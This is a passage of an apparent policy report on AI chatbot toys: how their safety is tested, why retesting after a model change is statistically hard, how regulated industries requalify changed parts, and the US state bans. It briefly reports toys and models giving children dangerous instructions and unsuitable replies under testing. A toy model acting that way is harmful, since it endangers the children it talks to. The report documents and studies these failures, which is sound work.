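Murray and colleagues do not report asking both models the same questions, so their results cannot be treated as a direct comparison. GPT-4o might also have explained how to light a match, and Mistral Large might also have discussed sex. Kumma's rules did fail to stop a second model from giving dangerous instructions, but the example does not show which model was safer, or whether the rules worked better on the model FoloToy had presumably written them for.

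In January 2026, Common Sense Media, a US organisation that reviews media and technology for families, published a broader assessment, *AI Risk Assessment*. Its researchers talked to three toys, Bondu, Miko 3 and Curio's Grem, using accounts with ages set from 6 to 13. They asked prepared questions and also played freely. They judged 27 per cent of the toys' replies unsuitable for children, including replies about self-harm and drugs, risky advice and unsafe roleplay. They recommended that children aged five and under not use AI toys.

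The 27 per cent figure probably overstates how often these toys say something unsuitable in everyday use, because the testers deliberately raised sensitive subjects. If it applied to ordinary play, and each reply were independent of the others, a child who heard ten replies would have a 96 per cent chance of hearing at least one unsuitable reply. Common Sense Media contrasts the figure with a poll in which just 4 per cent of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate. But the poll's figure is a share of parents, not of replies. Parents also miss much of what a toy says, and a third of them said they were unsure.

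The assessment is still relevant to model changes because it covers toys with all their safeguards in place, and those safeguards often failed under questioning. It does not show how much the model and the filter each contributed to the failures. Finding that out would require testing one toy twice with the same questions, changing only the model. Kumma's improvement after November 2025 does not show this either, because FoloToy may have changed the rules and the model at about the same time.

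### Changes behind an unchanged name

A toy's behaviour can change even when its maker has done nothing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 answered 21 per cent of a set of sensitive questions in March and 5 per cent in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2 to 8 per cent. A deployer whose software requested "GPT-4" could have received the newer version without changing its own code.

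The company that runs an open-weight model can also affect its behaviour, for example by compressing the model to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin, in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), compared the output of 31 commercial endpoints, each a Llama model run by a host, with output from the files Meta had published. Eleven of the 31 gave a detectably different range of replies. The researchers did not test whether the differences made the models less safe, but a toy maker that moves a model to a cheaper host cannot assume its old test results still apply.

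Later results show that models with similar names can also perform very differently. Herlin reports that GPT-5.2 Chat scored 12 points below GPT-5.2 on KORA. A test record that lists only "GPT-5.2" would therefore be ambiguous. To be useful, it would have to include the exact version, host, system prompt, filter settings and date.

### What a retest can establish

An afternoon's retest is enough to detect a large loss of safety. Suppose a toy maker switches to a model that refuses only 22.4 per cent of unsuitable questions, as the R1 model did under the third prompt. If the maker asks it ten such questions at random, the chance that the model refuses all ten is less than one in a million.

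Proving that failures are rare takes far more conversations. If a toy fails in a share *p* of its conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent conversations is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the failure rate *p* is 1 per cent and the number of test conversations *n* is 300, the chance of finding no failures is about 5 per cent. A tester who finds none can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit at this confidence level is 3 divided by *n*, as long as *n* is fairly large.

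The table applies this to a company whose toys hold 100,000 conversations a day, which 50,000 toys would reach if each child played twice.

| Conversations tested, no failures | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 53,000 |
| 104 | 2.8% | 2,800 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The first two rows match the size of a real test. KORA tested 11 conversational apps and held 104 conversations with each, four for each of 26 risks. That is enough to rank apps that fail often. But an app that passed all four conversations about self-harm could still fail in about half of such conversations. Even after 3,000 conversations without a failure, an app could still fail 100 times a day. The true number might be much lower, since the limit is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the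 test.

A toy maker would also find it hard to tell whether a new model is slightly worse than the old one. If the failure rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, a test of 300 conversations on each model would produce about three failures with the old model and six with the new one, a difference that chance could easily explain. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, the toy maker would need roughly 2,300 conversations with each model. Software can simulate that many conversations, but a small team cannot hold that many with the toy itself.

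### Long conversations and the wrong questions

These calculations assume that the conversations are independent. Replies within a conversation are not, because each depends on what came before. A tester who holds ten conversations of 30 replies each and sees no failure therefore has ten independent results. That puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 26 per cent of conversations, compared with 1 per cent if the tester had held 300 independent conversations. Asking one question 300 times has a similar weakness, since the tester learns a lot about that question and very little about others.

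The length of the test conversations also matters. If a model's safeguards tend to weaken after 20 minutes, 3,000 two-minute conversations will reveal almost nothing about that weakening. A toy maker could test for as long as children play, or it could limit the length of children's conversations to make short tests more relevant.

The calculations also hold only if the test questions resemble what children say to the toy. Suppose 2 per cent of conversations are with upset children at bedtime, and the toy handles half of those badly. Its overall failure rate is then 1 per cent, or 1,000 conversations a day in the example above. A test that included no such conversations could run through 3,000 others without a failure, which would suggest a failure rate of at most 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate.

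Safety tests often cover too few languages. Arif and colleagues translated their questions into Mandarin, Hindi and Urdu, and found that a model's score in English did not reliably predict its score in the other languages. Several smaller models did especially badly in Urdu. Tests that simulate children can also be unrealistic. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (2025) describes simulated children who type in run-on sentences without capital letters, whereas a toy's model receives speech that software has transcribed, sometimes wrongly.

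Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a failure. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues asked a second parent to rate replies that another parent had already rated, the two agreed 78 per cent of the time. An automatic judge may also miss some failures. If it missed three in ten, finding none in 300 conversations would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about 1.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent. Telling a child to ask a parent is usually good advice, but Arif and colleagues found that, of 65 replies to questions in which a parent or relative might be the one causing harm, about a quarter sent the child to a parent or family member without any caution. A judge that looked only for the words "ask a grown-up" would have passed those replies.

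## Requalification rules in regulated supply chains

A toy maker that changes the AI model in a talking bear may be able to keep selling it without telling anyone. If it changes the paint on a wooden toy car, US law requires a laboratory test of the new paint and a new safety certificate. Engineers call such repeated approval tests requalification, and makers of drugs, medical devices and cars must do them too.

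A requalification rule must specify what triggers the duty to requalify, who judges whether a change triggers it, what the company must test, who must approve the product before sale, and what record or penalty backs the rule. Industries answer these questions differently. A toy company can certify its own toy car once the paint has passed testing, while a drug company that switches a medicine from glass to plastic bottles may have to wait for a federal agency's permission.

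### A new paint supplier for a toy car

In the United States, a product for children 12 or younger needs a Children's Product Certificate if it falls under a federal children's safety rule, such as the limits on lead and small parts. In the certificate, the domestic manufacturer or importer declares that the product complies. The declaration must be based on tests by an outside laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal regulator, has accepted.

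The duty to retest after a material change comes from section 1107.23 in Title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which CustomsMobile's *Material change* reproduces. A material change is a change in a product's design, manufacturing process or source of parts that could affect whether it complies with the safety rules. The maker decides whether a change is material, but the duty covers any change that a maker "exercising due care knows, or should know" could affect compliance. Changing either a part or its supplier can be a material change.

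Suppose an American company imports red wooden toy cars, and its factory says it will switch to another firm's paint. CPSC's *Material Change Testing* uses almost the same example. The company first works out which safety rules the new paint could break. Paint on toys may contain at most 90 parts per million of lead, and nobody has yet measured the lead in this paint, so the change is material. The metal axles haven't changed, so the company needs to test only the paint.

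If the axle supplier had changed instead, the company might have had to retest the whole car. A laboratory can measure the lead in paint without the toy, but whether an axle comes loose and becomes a choking hazard depends on how it fits the wheels and the wood. The rules on testing parts separately, also on CustomsMobile, direct companies to test the finished product if there is any doubt.

In April the factory sends a sample of the new paint to an accepted laboratory. The sample can be liquid or a dried film, as long as it has the same composition as the paint on the cars. The company could also rely on a test that the paint supplier had already commissioned, but CPSC's *Component Part Testing* explains that the company would need access to the underlying documents, which identify the paint and its batch, the rules and test methods, the dates and results, and the laboratory. CPSC treats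 a certificate as invalid when the company accepted the supplier's papers without a reasonable review, even if the paint turns out to be fine.

Once the paint passes, the company can issue a new certificate that combines the original tests of the car with the new test of the paint. As the importer, it has to issue its own certificate rather than pass on one from the factory, according to CPSC's *FAQs Certification and Third Party Testing*.

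Since 8 July 2026, importers have also had to file their certificate data electronically before the goods enter the country (CPSC, 2026). For goods that first go to a foreign trade zone, a special customs area, the requirement begins on 8 January 2027. A company that imports the same cars repeatedly can store the data in CPSC's Product Registry. Its customs broker then submits identifiers for the certifier, the product and the version with each shipment, according to Product Law Perspective's *New CPSC eFiling Requirement* (2026). A new version identifier could therefore distinguish cars with the new paint from the old ones. The company must keep the certificate and the test records for at least five years (CustomsMobile, *Recordkeeping requirements*).

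The laboratory reports a result and the company certifies its own product, without any official approving the car. The regulator acts mainly afterwards, by asking for the records, stopping shipments or seeking penalties. US law forbids a company to issue a certificate it has reason to know is false.

### Sorting changes by the harm they could do

The rule for toys distinguishes only between material changes and all others. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead sorts changes to approved drugs by how much harm they could do, and the category determines how long the company must wait before selling the changed drug. The FDA's rule, in eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA*, applies to drugs sold under a new drug application (NDA), the file of evidence on which the FDA based its approval.

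| Potential to harm the drug's quality | What the company does | Wait before sale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Files a supplement to its application | Until the FDA approves | A plastic container instead of glass, if it may affect impurities |
| Moderate | Files a supplement | 30 days, unless the FDA objects | A new container seal that does not affect quality |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has named | Files a supplement | None once the FDA has received it | A stronger warning on the label |
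| Minimal | Describes the change in its next annual report | None | A code embossed on an ordinary tablet |

The company has to assess the effects of every manufacturing change before it distributes the drug, including changes it will report only in an annual report. It also first judges which category applies. But during the 30-day wait, the FDA can reply that the change needs full approval or that information is missing, and the company must then hold the drug back. If the FDA later rejects a change already in use, it can order the company to stop distribution.

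A drug company that learns of a new side effect can usually strengthen the warning on its label without waiting for the FDA to approve the change. This faster route matters because an approval process can delay improvements as well as mistakes.

The FDA's rule for medical devices makes fewer allowances for improvements. Many devices reach the market through a premarket notification (510(k)), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", or for a major change in its intended use. The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that the effect can be positive or negative. A maker that rewrites its software to prevent a known injury therefore probably has to submit a new 510(k) and get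 FDA clearance before selling the changed device.

The maker judges whether a change to its device requires a new 510(k) filing. If it decides not to file, it documents its reasons, and an FDA investigator can ask to see them. FDA's *Is a new 510(k) required for a modification to the device?* classifies changes called a "bug fix", "hot patch" or "tweak" as design changes like any other. A change that only strengthens cybersecurity or only returns the software to its cleared specification usually needs no filing.

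If a maker's risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker has to file with the FDA even when every routine test goes well. A maker that had decided not to file has to reconsider if a test gives an unexpected result. The FDA also warns that ordinary statistics can't give the probability of a software failure. When a maker can't estimate the chance of harm, it should judge the risk by how severe the harm would be.

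The FDA also tells makers to compare a changed device with the last version the FDA cleared, which may be several updates old. Suppose that cleared software detects 95 per cent of disease cases, that its maker regards a loss of more than 2 percentage points as significant, and that each of five updates lowers detection by 1 percentage point. No single update exceeds the maker's threshold, but the third brings the total loss since clearance to 3 points, which does.

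| Version | Cases detected | Loss since previous version | Loss since cleared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | 95% | – | – |
| Update 1 | 94% | 1 point | 1 point |
| Update 2 | 93% | 1 point | 2 points |
| Update 3 | 92% | 1 point | 3 points |
| Update 4 | 91% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Update 5 | 90% | 1 point | 5 points |

A maker that compared each update only with the previous version would never find a significant loss, even though the software would end up missing twice as many cases as when the FDA cleared it. The maker would catch the problem at the third update if it compared each update with the cleared version.

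### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

Developers may want to retrain AI software every few months, which makes waiting for clearance less practical than it is for a device that changes every few years. The FDA therefore lets makers of AI devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without filing again.

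FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The August 2025 version keeps all three. Like other FDA guidance, the document does not bind companies, but the law requires a maker to have the FDA's authorisation before it uses a plan.

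For example, the maker of software that looks for skin cancer in photographs from one make of camera might say in its plan that it expects to add other cameras later. The protocol might require the software to find at least 95 per cent of cancers in 1,000 photographs from each camera, none of which the maker has used for training. If the software finds 96 per cent with a new camera and meets the plan's other criteria, the maker can release the update. If it finds 93 per cent, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. The maker may repeat the test only if it finds that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged set of photographs.

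The FDA recommends that these plans cover a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, and the device must keep its intended use. The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the version before it, to guard against the gradual loss shown in the table. A maker that departs from its plan generally puts an illegal product on the market, which the FDA can seize or ask a court to block. To change the plan, the maker usually has to go back to the FDA.

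Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised such plans in all three of its main review processes for devices. Drug companies can similarly ask the FDA to approve a protocol of tests for a given type of manufacturing change. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company may be able to report such changes in a lower category, with a shorter wait.

Advance approval addresses the common objection that requalification punishes companies for keeping their products up to date. But it works only for changes a company can foresee. A maker that suddenly loses a supplier may need a replacement that no plan covers.

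### Car parts and the customer's signature

Carmakers do for car parts much of what the FDA does for drugs. A supplier of brake hoses, for example, has to get the carmaker's approval through the Production Part Approval Process (PPAP). The Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), a US trade body, publishes the standard, and the fourth edition, from 2006, is still current. AIAG calls PPAP "the contractual submission for the part" in a course description in its *Quality Core Tools*, so PPAP binds the supplier through its contract with the carmaker.

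According to *PPAP*, a guide by the consultancy Kaizen, the supplier must apply for approval when a part is new, its design changes, a supplier or source of material changes, or the tooling is replaced. The application can include up to 18 items, such as drawings, measurements, test results, an analysis of possible failures and sample parts. Assembly Magazine reports that parts cannot enter the customer's assembly plant without the customer's signature.

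PPAP covers both the part and the process that makes it. According to AIAG's *Production Part Approval Process (PPAP)* (2006), its purpose is to find out whether the supplier understands the requirements and can meet them consistently "during an actual production run at the quoted production rate", so ten perfect hoses made by hand in a workshop would not be enough.

Germany's carmakers have a similar procedure, which their trade association, VDA, revised in January 2026. VDA's *Quality Assurance of Supplies* (2026) explains in more detail when a supplier has to tell its customer about a change. A team from several departments answers a series of questions, such as whether the change affects safety, legal requirements or the way the part fits. If any answer is "yes", the supplier must involve the customer. The team must treat "not sure", "maybe" and "don't know" as "yes", so a supplier can't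 avoid involving the customer by leaving a question uninvestigated.

The customer then has two weeks to react. If it doesn't, the supplier asks again and sets a second deadline, after which the supplier may approve the change itself. A drug company can likewise go ahead with a moderate change if it hears nothing, but it has to keep waiting if the change is major.

VDA's procedure covers software, both as a product and as part of one. The association only recommends the procedure, but a carmaker can make it compulsory by contract. Some contracts also require suppliers to keep records for years. *Appendix D Daimler CSR*, issued by the car-parts company Motherson to its own suppliers, requires them to keep approval documents for Daimler parts for 15 years after series production ends.

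### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a company to repeat the assessment of a high-risk AI system after a substantial modification. A modification is substantial if it is made after the system goes on sale, was not foreseen in the original assessment, and either affects compliance with the act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The act's preamble gives a new software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance. For systems that continue to learn after sale, changes that the company planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial, which gives companies much the same freedom as an FDA change control plan.

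The company that sells the system under its own name has to judge whether a change is substantial. For AI in a toy, that would normally be the toy maker. If another company makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, it takes over the legal duties of the original seller.

Under the rule, AI in a toy is high-risk only if it meets two conditions: it must be a safety component or the toy itself, and EU toy law must require an outside body to assess the product. EU toy law lets makers assess their own toys when official technical standards cover all the relevant hazards and the maker has followed them. It is debatable which chatbot toys meet both conditions for high-risk status.

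The AI Act originally set 2 August 2027 as the starting date for these duties on AI in toys and other regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028, and in 2026 both the European Parliament and the member states backed a delay. A system already on sale by the starting date must meet the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

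The EU's Toy Safety Regulation of 2025 applies from 1 August 2030, and a 2009 directive governs toys until then. Under both laws, a maker whose toy has been through an outside assessment must tell the assessor, known as a notified body, about any modification that could affect compliance. The notified body decides whether the toy needs further approval. A maker that assessed its own toy must keep that assessment up to date. The new regulation introduces a digital product passport, an electronic record of the toy's compliance that customs officers and buyers can open by scanning a code.

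### The five systems compared

| System | Trigger | Who judges | Test | Approval before sale | Record or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US children's products | Change that could affect compliance with a children's safety rule | Maker or importer | Changed part or whole product, at an accepted laboratory | None; the company issues a new certificate after a pass | Records for five years; penalties for false certificates |
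| US drugs | Change to anything fixed in the approval | Company; the FDA can overrule it | Studies of the effect on the drug | FDA for major changes; usually a 30-day wait for moderate ones | Supplements and annual reports; order to stop distribution |
| US medical devices (510(k)) | Change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change in intended use | Maker | Changed device, compared with the cleared one | FDA, unless an authorised plan covers the change | Written reasons for not filing; seizure or court order |
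| Car parts | New design, tooling, supplier or source of material | Supplier, under rules agreed with the customer | Parts from a real production run | Customer | Approval file; refusal of the parts |
| EU toys and high-risk AI | Unforeseen change that affects compliance or purpose (AI); modification that could affect compliance (toys) | Maker | Product against the legal requirements | Notified body where the law requires one | Technical file for ten years; under the AI Act, fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |

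In all five systems, the company making the change judges first whether it has to do anything. This is hard to avoid because the company is the first to know about the change, but it also has the most to gain from calling it minor. The systems counter this in different ways. CPSC holds a toy maker responsible for what it should have known, the FDA can move a drug change into a higher category, and VDA treats doubt as a "yes". A rule that only required companies to report important changes would have none of these protections.

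All these rules also depend on a written specification. The toy company could tell that its new paint was acceptable because the law limits lead to 90 parts per million. A carmaker's drawing sets the specification for a brake hose, and the approved application sets it for a drug. Without a specification, a company can show that a new part differs from the old one, but not whether it is good enough. Writing a specification for what a toy may say to a child is much harder.

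The changed part also has to be identifiable. CPSC's rules require records that link a test to a particular batch of paint and name everyone who did the testing. The company can therefore retest the paint without retesting the axles. If it couldn't tell which cars had which paint, it wouldn't know whether the paint on a given car had passed.

The parties must also accept the same test, and preferably agree on the pass mark before anyone sees the result. Two competent laboratories testing the same paint should find about the same amount of lead. The FDA's change control plans show that regulators can do something similar for AI, at least for software with a narrow task and known right answers, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a cancer.

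Finally, somebody other than the maker must be able to refuse the product. This power is strongest in drugs and cars, where the FDA or the customer can reject a product before it reaches the public. It is weakest in US toys, where even an honest laboratory can reject a bad batch of paint only if the company sends in a sample.

### Hidden changes and false certificates

The toy rules grew out of an undeclared change of paint. In August 2007 Mattel recalled about 1.5 million Fisher-Price toys because a Chinese manufacturer had used paint containing lead. Less than two weeks later it recalled several hundred thousand toy cars. A subcontractor was supposed to use paint supplied by the main manufacturer, but had bought paint from an unauthorised firm without telling Mattel. Mattel had a specification, approved suppliers and a contractual right to refuse the toys, but it didn't know that the paint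 had changed. In 2008 Congress responded with a law that lowered the lead limits and required outside testing of children's products, including after a material change.

Toy recalls then fell from 172 in fiscal year 2008 to 31 in 2013, according to the CPSC. The new law probably contributed, but the rule on material change contributed little, because it took effect only in February 2013, after most of the decline. Stricter limits, the first round of outside testing and greater caution among toy companies after 2007 are more likely causes.

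Changes can also go unnoticed even when a company has approved them. The ignition switch in some General Motors cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2006 an engineer at the company approved a stronger switch, which kept the old part number. When investigators later asked why only the older cars had the fault, the company's records listed the same part for old and new cars. An engineer working for a family that was suing the company found the difference by comparing switches. The unchanged part number helped delay the recall, which began in 2014 and eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. General Motors' compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths caused by the faulty switch.

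A complete set of documents can still contain false test reports. In 2017 the Japanese metal producer Kobe Steel admitted that its employees had falsified quality data on products for about 500 customers, including carmakers. In 2013 a US subsidiary of the Indian drug company Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to charges that included making false statements to the FDA, and the company agreed to pay $500 million. The FDA has much stronger powers than any toy regulator, but it still needed a former Ranbaxy employee, Dinesh Thakur, to report the fraud.

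These cases show how the systems fail but not how often, because nobody can count the undeclared changes that caused no harm or the dangerous parts that suppliers withdrew because they knew a test was coming. The cases suggest that deliberate concealment is harder to stop than carelessness. When a customer asks for a paint's batch number, a supplier that forgot to mention new paint may remember, but one that wants to hide the change can copy the number from the old tin.

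CPSC's electronic filing is meant to catch more of this at the border. When the filing began, CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, said that millions of shipments go directly to consumers and often bypass ordinary shops. CPSC gets certificate data before the goods arrive, so it can look for missing certificates and choose which shipments to open. But the filing adds no new tests. If an importer entered an old certificate for toy cars with new paint, the file would be complete, and an inspector would have to test the paint to discover the difference.

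## Duties on deployers: retesting when the model changes, or a ban on sale

A US company that changes the paint on a toy car has to test the new paint, whoever supplies it. A similar duty for chatbot toys would require the deployer to retest a toy whenever its model changed, and to keep the new model away from children until the toy passed. Unlike a provider's usage policy, the duty would still apply after the toy maker left that provider.

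The argument for making deployers retest a toy when its model changes has four premises: the model is a part whose change can affect the toy's safety, the deployer knows when the model changes, a suitable test exists, and someone other than the deployer checks the result. California and New York have instead banned the sale of certain chatbot toys, whichever provider's model they use.

### A part that also changes toys already sold

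The tests by Khoo and colleagues showed that changing the model can remove most of a product's protection even if the prompt stays the same. The case for retesting is weaker for a toy whose model only chooses between approved stories, so a retesting duty could exempt such toys.

A laboratory would have to test the model in the finished toy, because what the toy says also depends on its system prompt and filter. A provider's own safety test of the model therefore can't replace a test of the toy.

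A deployer can change the model behind every toy it has already sold by editing a setting on its server, whereas a change of paint affects only toys made afterwards. A retesting duty would therefore have to cover the toy's online service for as long as the company runs it, because a duty limited to new stock would miss the toys children already have.

### No US rule on what a toy may say

Under present US law, a model change alone almost certainly does not require a retest, because no children's safety rule covers a toy's conversation. The main rule for toys is F963, a compulsory standard under US law written by ASTM International, a private standards organisation. Congress made it compulsory, and the current edition is *ASTM F963-23* (2023). According to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth-Murkowski Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children from Dangers of AI Toys* (2026), federal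 standards cover hazards such as choking, lead and flammability but not the AI inside a toy. F963 does limit how loud a toy may be, so making a talking bear louder could require a new test even though changing its model would not.

In January 2026 three senators asked the CPSC what independent testing AI toys undergo and whether the agency needed more authority (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Klobuchar, Markey Raise Concerns on the Use of AI in Toys*). The CPSC replied on 13 February that it deals with physical injury and has no authority to evaluate mental or emotional harm, according to a law firm's article, *Maryland's AI Toy Safety Act*. Three days later the agency's acting chairman, Peter A. Feldman, repeated the point to toy companies, saying the CPSC is "not a content regulator" (*Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2026).

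A child who follows a toy's instructions and burns herself with a match has suffered a physical injury. But Feldman also excluded physical harm unless a product's "physical characteristics or operation" proximately cause it. Whether talking is part of a talking toy's operation is debatable. He added that the agency had found no evidence of AI in toys injuring children. This is only mildly reassuring, because a hospital record of a burn is unlikely to mention what a toy said beforehand.

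The toy standard could provide a rule, because updates to it can become mandatory. Feldman told companies that the CPSC was looking to them to set standards, but only ones consistent with its reading of the law. The CPSC might therefore decline to enforce a test for sexual or manipulative conversation if the ASTM committee wrote one. ASTM International's *Subcommittee F15.22 on Toy Safety* lists seven proposed revisions of F963 only by number, so it is unclear from the list whether any of them concerns speech.

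ASTM has gone further in F3463, its guide to internet-connected products. In ASTM International's *ASTM Revises Connected Consumer Products Standard*, member Travis Norton says companies should assess the safety of an AI product before they put it on the market. But a guide does not create a legal duty to retest. The Toy Association, the US industry body, is also developing voluntary AI guidelines, according to its *AI in Toys* (2026).

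The EU's new Toy Safety Regulation is broader than the US rules because it also covers the effects of digital toys on children's mental health. But it applies only from August 2030, and toy makers will need standards for testing these effects. The main European toy standards, the EN 71 series, deal with hazards such as small parts, fire and chemicals.

### Knowing when the model has changed

A deployer that moves from OpenAI to Mistral knows that it has changed model, but it may not know when a provider updates a model without changing its name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023. Critics of a retesting duty can reasonably object that deployers can't retest after a change they haven't heard about.

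Toy makers can avoid much of this problem by using a fixed version of a model, since providers often let customers request a dated version instead of the latest one. A law could require toy makers to use fixed versions where they exist, and to get a contractual promise of notice before the model changes where they don't. It could also require them to turn off a gateway's automatic fallbacks unless they had tested each one. Providers eventually retire fixed versions, but they often give two months' notice, which is enough time for a test.

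Some changes would still go unnoticed, such as a host compressing an open-weight model to save money. A toy maker can check for these by sending the toy's server the same questions every night. Suppose a toy normally answers 3 of 100 questions that it should refuse. If nothing has changed, the chance that it answers 10 or more on a given night is about one in a thousand, assuming that the answers vary independently. This test would detect a large loss of safety within a day, but not a small one.

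The rule on paint already holds a toy company responsible for changes it should have known about. If the same standard applied to models, a company would be responsible if it ignored a provider's notice of a change, but not if it had no way to detect the change.

### A test, a pass mark and someone to check

Tests for unsuitable conversation exist, such as PIRG's and KORA's, but there is no agreed test for legal use. A regulator would have to choose the questions, the length of the conversations and the number of failures to allow. It would also have to keep some questions secret, since a toy maker could otherwise write a filter that blocked only the published ones.

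Ranking two versions of a toy is easier than deciding whether either is good enough, so a rule could require a changed toy to do no worse than the version that first passed. This works only if the first version was good; the original Kumma, for example, would have set a very low standard. The first approval therefore needs an absolute pass mark, after which tests can compare versions.

The Maryland General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act* (2026), came closest to creating this duty. It would have required a safety assessment before sale, every year afterwards, and after "any significant change" to a toy's AI features. It would have applied to makers, importers, distributors and sellers. A violation could have led to a compulsory recall and a penalty of up to $50,000.

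The bill did not define a significant change, so a company could have argued that switching to a new model while keeping the same system prompt was a minor change. The assessment only had to describe the foreseeable risks and how the company would reduce them, which a toy maker could have done without holding any test conversations. The bill did not require testing, although the company would have had to publish the results of "any testing" it did.

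The bill's provisions for checking were stronger. A panel in the attorney general's office would have audited toys independently, and parents could have read a public summary of each assessment. If a company reported 1 failure in 300 conversations and an auditor found 30 in the same test, the company would have had to explain the difference. An auditor can make this comparison by buying the toy in a shop, without access to the maker's server.

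The technology trade group TechNet opposed the bill at a hearing in March 2026, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026). The bill later died, according to Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys*.

### Kumma under a three-tier scheme

Models change so often that a full laboratory test after every change could be impractical. Toy regulators could instead sort changes by risk and approve some in advance, as drug and device regulators do. This is how that might work for Kumma.

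| Change | Test before children use the new model | Who checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update from the same provider | Short standard test, compared with the last version and the first approved one | FoloToy; a regulator can ask for the results | Exact version, date and scores |
| New provider | Full test of the bear, including long conversations | Outside laboratory | New certificate naming the model and host |
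| Menu that lets the owner choose | Full test with every model on the menu | Outside laboratory | Separate entry for each model |

An authorised move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 would have counted as an update from the same provider. FoloToy would have run the short test with its own system prompt and filters, and could have released the update the same day if the bear passed. But one provider's models can differ widely in safety, so the scheme should require a full test whenever the short test shows a substantial loss of safety.

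Moving the Kumma bear from OpenAI to Coze would require the full test even if FoloToy left its system prompt unchanged. FoloToy would also have had to name the model it tested, so reporters would not have had to guess which model Kumma used, and PIRG could have linked its later results to a particular model.

A suspended company can't keep using the old model while it tests a new one. Without preparation, FoloToy would have had to leave its bears silent or limit them to recorded stories. The equivalent of a predetermined change control plan would let the company test a Mistral model in advance and switch to it on the day of a suspension. FoloToy would then lose fewer sales, so the suspension would punish it less, but it matters more that children would get a model that had passed the test.

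For a menu, FoloToy would have to test the bear with each model that an owner could select. A long menu also gives unsafe models more chances to pass by luck. Suppose four models each fail in 1 per cent of conversations, and the test allows no failures in 300 conversations. Each model has about a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> = 18.5 per cent.

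The cheapest way to comply would be to remove the menu of models. Parents would lose little, since few of them can judge which model is safest for a five-year-old.

### Small firms and safer models

A fixed testing cost burdens small companies most. If a full test cost $30,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would add $3 per bear for a company that sells 10,000 bears and $100 per bear, more than Kumma's price, for one that sells 300. In its official analysis of the Maryland bill, the state's General Assembly called the bill's effect on small businesses "meaningful".

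Exempting small sellers would leave out many of the companies that a provider's suspension is least likely to deter. Letting them share tests would be better. If 50 toy brands buy the same voice module, with the same model, system prompt and filter, its supplier can pay for one full test, and each brand can run a short check on its own toy. A brand that rewrote the system prompt would need its own full test. The CPSC already makes a similar compromise by excusing very small makers from outside tests for some toy rules, but not for lead in paint.

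A retest could also keep children on a worse model for longer. Suppose a company's toys hold 100,000 conversations a day and 1 per cent go badly, giving 1,000 failures a day. If a new model would halve the failures, a ten-day test would allow 5,000 that an immediate change would have prevented. But if the new model would double them and nobody would notice for 180 days, skipping the test would cause 180,000 extra failures. A test that detects such a model 80 per cent of the time would prevent 144,000 of them on average.

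Let *q* be the chance that the new model is worse, and assume that it is otherwise better. Testing first reduces harm if

144,000*q* > 5,000(1 − *q*),

which is true when *q* is above about 3.4 per cent. The real chance is probably higher than that, as several newer models from OpenAI and xAI scored worse on KORA than earlier ones. The balance would change if the old model were already doing serious harm. The company should then withdraw it at once, and a law could let it add a stricter filter without waiting, much as drug companies can strengthen a warning before the FDA approves it.

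### Bans in California and New York

A legislature can avoid questions about model changes by regulating the product directly. California and New York have both temporarily banned chatbot toys. GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces California's law, and New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains New York's.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 10 September 2026 | 24 November 2026 |
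| In force | Until 1 January 2031 | 22 February 2027, for five years |
| Toys covered | For play by children under 16 | For play by children of 12 or under |
| Prohibited acts | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale, offering to retailers | Making, selling, exchanging, holding for sale, distributing |
| Chatbots covered | Those that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs | Those designed to simulate a lasting human-like relationship |
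| Exemptions | Business tools, narrow video-game characters, some voice-assistant speakers | Customer service, internal business tools, efficiency, research and technical assistance |
| Penalty | Private lawsuits | Up to $15,000 a day for each violation |

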